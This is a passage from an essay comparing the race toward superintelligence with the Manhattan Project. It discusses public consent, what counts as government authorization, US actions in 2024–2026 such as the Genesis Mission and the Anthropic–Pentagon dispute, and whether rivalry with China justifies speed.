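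But these votes were mainly about electricity bills, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. A statewide vote in California on Proposition 45 was even harder to interpret. KALW's *State voters appear to reject ballot measure* (2026) says the proposition would have changed environmental review for housing, transport, clean energy and broadband. Opponents said it could speed up data centres, and its sponsor denied that it would let them avoid review. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI’s Credibility Problem* interprets the elections as a sign of distrust of executives who talk of destroying humanity while "racing to sell it to you", not as a rejection of AI itself. Even if a town had voted in favour of a data centre, that would not have meant it consented to superintelligence.

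A town also cannot protect itself from an uncontrolled AI system by refusing a data centre. It can keep out the building's noise and demand for water, but the risk stays the same if the company builds in the next county. A Kansas measure still offers a useful model. It bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. A national law could likewise ban AI systems above a stated level of danger until voters or their representatives approved them.

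Galloway notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who break it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a ban, along with a pause in advanced AI development. She was responding to Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned against a "handover" of society to AI. A bill raises the question of consent more directly than a vote on a data centre does, because its supporters must define what it covers, witnesses can dispute the risk in public, and voters can see how each member voted. But rejecting a ban would not amount to approving any particular system.

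### Whether asking is easier than in wartime

The Army could argue that warning the families near the Trinity test would alert Japan. AI companies have no comparable reason to keep the public from deciding about superintelligence. Their leaders discuss it on television, and legislators can debate it openly. In democracies, the lack of formal approval is therefore less excusable than it was in 1945.

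The argument is weaker for everyone else. Governments can negotiate a treaty more easily in peacetime, but doing so would still take years, and many people would have no real influence over what their governments signed. Children and future people can't consent now, just as they couldn't during the war. For them, the most anyone can do is keep the risk low and choose as a careful guardian would.

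Not all the blame belongs to the executives. They cannot call a national referendum, because the American constitution does not provide for one. But a chief executive can ask Congress to require its approval before any company trains a system above a certain level of danger, and can hold back his own system until Congress answers. If he believes that one more system might kill everyone, it is hard to see why the public's failure to stop him should count as permission.

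Defenders of the industry can reply that no general technology has ever had to pass such a test. Nobody held a vote before people built the first printing presses, electric motors or computers, and if everyone had needed to agree, we might have none of them. Voters in 1900 also could not have understood what they were approving, since nobody knew what electricity would make possible. This is a good objection to requiring public consent for AI as a whole, since it would be absurd to hold a referendum before a hospital could use software to detect sepsis.

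But the makers of electric motors did not say that their next model might kill everyone. People have often insisted on approval before a product is sold when they expected it to cause serious harm. A company must satisfy regulators before it sells a new drug, for example. Nearly three-quarters of the adults in the Bryson Gillette poll wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Voters have sometimes decided for themselves whether to use a dangerous technology. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a nuclear power station already built at Zwentendorf, and it never opened.

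## Governments, China and the claim of a new Manhattan Project, 2024–2026

The physicists who built the atomic bomb were working against a wartime enemy and under a president's order. The AI leaders had neither when they founded their companies, but since 2024 American officials have increasingly described AI as a national race against China. If the officials are right, two of the largest differences between the groups are shrinking.

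### A Manhattan Project in name

The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. By this the commissioners, who advise Congress on China, meant systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They wanted the government to give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give AI projects a "DX rating", the highest priority for supplies under American defence rules. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

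Neither measure would have put the government in command of the work, as the Army was from 1942, and neither addressed whether anyone could control the result. The Manhattan Project had both public money and public control, but the commissioners were asking mainly for money. Axios (2025) reported that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, while neither the administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.

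On 28 February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched its uranium. In a speech reported by WPLN, he said, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," and added that the United States had to win this race too. A photograph in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* shows OpenAI's Greg Brockman beside him. Wright later wrote on X that the AI race "is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. In these remarks Wright told companies that the government wanted them to succeed, but he gave them no instructions.

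President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 in an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The programme is much narrower than that comparison suggests. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform that joins government supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. Researchers are to use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order does not call for building artificial general intelligence, and it names no enemy. It directs government agencies, not companies, and only as far as Congress provides the money.

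By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is about 1% of what Forbes India expected large technology companies to spend on AI data centres and chips that year. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft instead included about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said it could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". Legislators in 2026 knew what they were being asked to fund and could refuse, unlike most members of Congress in 1944, who funded the bomb without knowing what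 it was.

A commentary published by CAFE contrasts the government-owned atomic bomb, built for a war Congress had declared, with the Genesis platform, whose private partners still have to settle their commercial terms. Private companies helped with both projects, so the important difference is who controls the inventions. Roosevelt's officials took the patent rights to the bomb, while Trump's order leaves the Energy Secretary to decide who will own and sell what the partners invent.

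### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists Anthropic as a Genesis partner. The company also had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes how this relationship broke down. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let them carry out mass surveillance of Americans or operate fully autonomous weapons.

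Anthropic said in a public statement that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its restrictions. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* explains that the act lets the White House compel an American company to produce goods for national defence. Security Management also reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened to use both the label and the act. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want to use AI to develop such weapons.

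Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger and another treated Claude as essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because an army that depends on a product has more reason to worry if the seller can restrict it.

Amodei still refused, and Hegseth excluded the company instead of compelling it. On 3 March 2026 he formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because officials had used two laws. In August a California judge ruled for the company and called the label "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The law in that case covers sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic was only enforcing its contract.

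The other law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as such manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

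Amodei set limits on how the military could use his product and kept to them when that meant losing a customer. He compares well on this point with Oppenheimer and the other scientific advisers of 1945, who did not ask for a say over targets or warnings in return for their work. Amodei was also much freer than a drafted soldier at Los Alamos, since nobody carried out the threat to compel him.

Amodei was deciding only what his company would sell, not which lawful weapons an elected government may have. One can object to a private executive making the second decision, but the Pentagon could still buy from a competitor, just as the Army could build the bomb without Lise Meitner. If an AI system escaped control, nobody would have that kind of choice.

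### What counts as authorization

A government can order work, buy its results, permit it or simply not forbid it. These transfer different amounts of responsibility, though people often treat them all as official approval.

A government takes on the most responsibility when it orders the work, and much less when it only buys a product. Roosevelt told the Army to build the bomb, so he shared responsibility for the decision with everyone who carried it out. A city that buys buses has approved the buses, but not the waste that their manufacturer pours into a river. The Pentagon's contract likewise covered military use of Claude and did not authorize Anthropic to train a more dangerous successor.

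Permission counts as authorization if the body granting it is entitled to decide, knows the danger and could refuse. Drug regulators meet those conditions, but American federal law requires no comparable review before anyone trains a frontier model.

| What the government does | Example from 2024–2026 | Does it authorize building a more dangerous system? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the work | None at the frontier. The Pentagon threatened compulsion only over uses of Claude | Yes, if the order covers that system and whoever gives it has the authority and knows the danger |
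| Buys the product | The Pentagon's $200 million contract with Anthropic | No. It approves the purchase and the agreed uses |
| Permits the work after review | None in federal law for training a frontier model | Yes, for the system and period that the permit covers |
| Does not forbid the work | Most frontier training | No |

The government did impose a brief restriction on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and the company's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it the day before the letter, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing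 Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days.

Rasser complains that officials have no standard process for examining AI models. If that is so, an AI leader cannot fairly infer that the government approves of the models it leaves alone, even though it can stop one in an afternoon. The legal basis for the June order was also uncertain. The government had relied on export law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server.

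The White House and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord in September 2026, and in October Trump named someone to lead a new federal office for advanced AI. Neither step amounts to approval of any company's AI systems. Companies can break their promises under the accord without breaking the law. The new office could one day review systems and reject some of them.

A better argument for a public mandate is that voters elected Trump, who openly wants American companies to win, and the companies are doing what he wants. They therefore have more political support than OpenAI had in 2015. But a president who tells an industry to win has not considered whether a particular system is worth a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and people outside the United States did not elect him.

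### One person's decision to release

Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful mainly as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, which many Americans dislike. The heads of frontier AI companies also make release decisions alone. But voters chose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the executives answer to investors and "possess no democratic mandate".

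She is right about the difference in mandate. A board can dismiss an executive, but its job is mostly to protect the company, and a board that wants growth may dismiss him for being too cautious.

The June order complicates her case for government oversight. One official stopped two models with a letter, based on evidence the public could not see. Three months earlier, another part of the same government had punished the company. Moving the decision from a company executive to a cabinet secretary would give it to someone who answers to an elected president, but one person could still make it alone. Gibbons wants rules that apply to every developer. Rasser proposes an agency created by law, with its own emergency powers and protection against capture by companies or politicians. That would be closer to authorization than anything the executives or Lutnick had in 2026.

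Gibbons also points out that nuclear states try to keep their weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. Officials who believed that frontier AI was a second atomic bomb would be very unlikely to let companies sell subscriptions to it.

### Whether later approval covers earlier choices

If Congress passed a licensing law next year, a licensed company would have public authority to continue. It is less clear that the licence would also cover the decision in 2015 to start.

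The law deals with a simpler version of this problem when an employee buys a van for his firm without permission. The firm can adopt the purchase afterwards and is then bound as if it had agreed from the start, but only if the employee was acting for the firm and the firm knows the important facts when it agrees. The founders of OpenAI were not acting for the United States government. They chose a project, found private money and kept the right to change its purpose.

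Later approval also cannot make an earlier gamble safe. If a man drives home drunk and his passengers forgive him the next morning, they may drop their complaint, but he still endangered them and everyone else on the road. Approval can settle who is responsible from now on, and perhaps who pays for past damage. Whether the founders were right in 2015 depends on what they knew and what else they could have done.

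The founders' choices may also have left the government with fewer options. A legislature that might have refused to let anyone start a race may agree to continue one because several companies and a foreign country are already in it. The refugees who wrote to Roosevelt and the British government avoided this problem by asking before anyone had built anything.

### China as the enemy

AI leaders who say they must hurry because of China are claiming defensive necessity, so their argument has to pass the same tests as the case for an Allied bomb.

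There is real evidence of Chinese aggression. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes violent attempts to block Philippine supplies to a disputed shoal, large military exercises around Taiwan and exports that help Russia fight in Ukraine. China's neighbours have good reason to be afraid, though China has made no conquests like Germany's before 1940. This evidence concerns China's foreign policy in general, and AI appears in the introduction to the commission's report only in a list of industries that China subsidises in pursuit of self-sufficiency and global dominance.

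Evidence about China's aims for AI is weaker. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race to that plan. But a country might want to lead an industry just to get richer. Trump's Genesis order also describes a race for "global technology dominance", so treating such language as proof of hostile intent would also implicate the United States.

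Chinese companies already sell advanced AI, so China's ability to build it is much easier to establish than Germany's ability to build an atomic bomb was in 1940. But these sales don't show that the companies are close to superintelligence, or that the Chinese government has ordered them to build it. AI executives have no spies to find out whether either is true, so they rely partly on government officials, some of whom learned about the race from AI executives.

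Transformer gives several examples of this. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the president, "America Must Win the AI War." Tooze describes something similar in the nuclear arms race, on which the United States spent about $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of that money went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. A warning can be accurate even if it benefits the person giving it, but a government that hears one from a contractor should check it with someone who has no financial interest in the matter.

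The absence of war matters most to whether anything safer than racing would work. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues that nobody today can cite a world war or an "existential adversary" as an excuse. It is right about war but dismisses the adversary too quickly, because a war over Taiwan would be terrible and advanced AI might help China win it. Still, the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, whereas Britain could not negotiate with Hitler in 1940. The talks may fail, but until someone seriously tries them, an AI leader cannot say that only speed will work.

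The commissioners themselves proposed other ways of slowing China, including more staff to enforce export controls and a task force to limit China's access to advanced technology. They admit that China moves production abroad to avoid restrictions, so these measures are only partly effective. But the measures do slow China without making an American system harder to control.

The argument also lacks a stopping point like the one Joseph Rotblat set himself, because a country trying to stay ahead can always fall behind. Neither the commissioners' stated goal of "AGI leadership" nor Wright's call to win the race specifies when a company has done enough.

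### For and against speed

The best reason to hurry is that a lead can leave time for caution later. If American companies are a year ahead when they reach a dangerous stage, they can spend six months making their systems safe and still be first. If they are level with China, neither side will dare to stop. A lead also gives American negotiators something to offer in a treaty. And if advanced AI made one government permanently stronger than all the others, it would matter a great deal whether that government tolerates opposition. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, goes further and calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

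This reasoning depends heavily on how likely a leader thinks people are to lose control of AI. Suppose permanent domination by an authoritarian state would be half as bad as extinction. If racing adds five percentage points to the chance of extinction, it must cut the chance of domination by more than ten points to be worthwhile. If it adds 0.1 points, a cut of more than 0.2 points is enough. Leaders who think AI is fairly safe can therefore cite China as a reason for speed much more easily than Musk, who puts the risk at up to 20%.

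Racing may also do less to prevent domination than its supporters expect. If China speeds up in response, both countries take more risk and neither gains much of a lead. China could steal what American companies build, as the Soviet Union stole from the Manhattan Project. An American company or president with overwhelming power could dominate people too. A lead makes the world safer only if somebody eventually uses the extra time to work on safety. The companies have been reluctant to do this alone, and Trump has refused to require it.

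The American government has not behaved as though it were in a desperate race. It excluded one of the country's strongest AI companies from military work, and its export order took two of the country's most capable models offline. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports that the government proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion while promoting Genesis. The foundation paid for decades of research that led to modern AI. It is hard to imagine Groves making these decisions in 1943, though they may only show that different officials want different things.

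The rivalry is already a good reason to study what China is doing, protect models from theft, restrict exports of advanced chips and prepare defences. It would also be a good reason to hurry if there were evidence that China was close to building a system it meant to use against others, talks had failed, and hurrying added little to the risk of losing control. An executive cannot establish China's intentions or conduct the talks himself, but he can tell the government what he knows, ask it to decide, and accept its decision even if he has to slow down.
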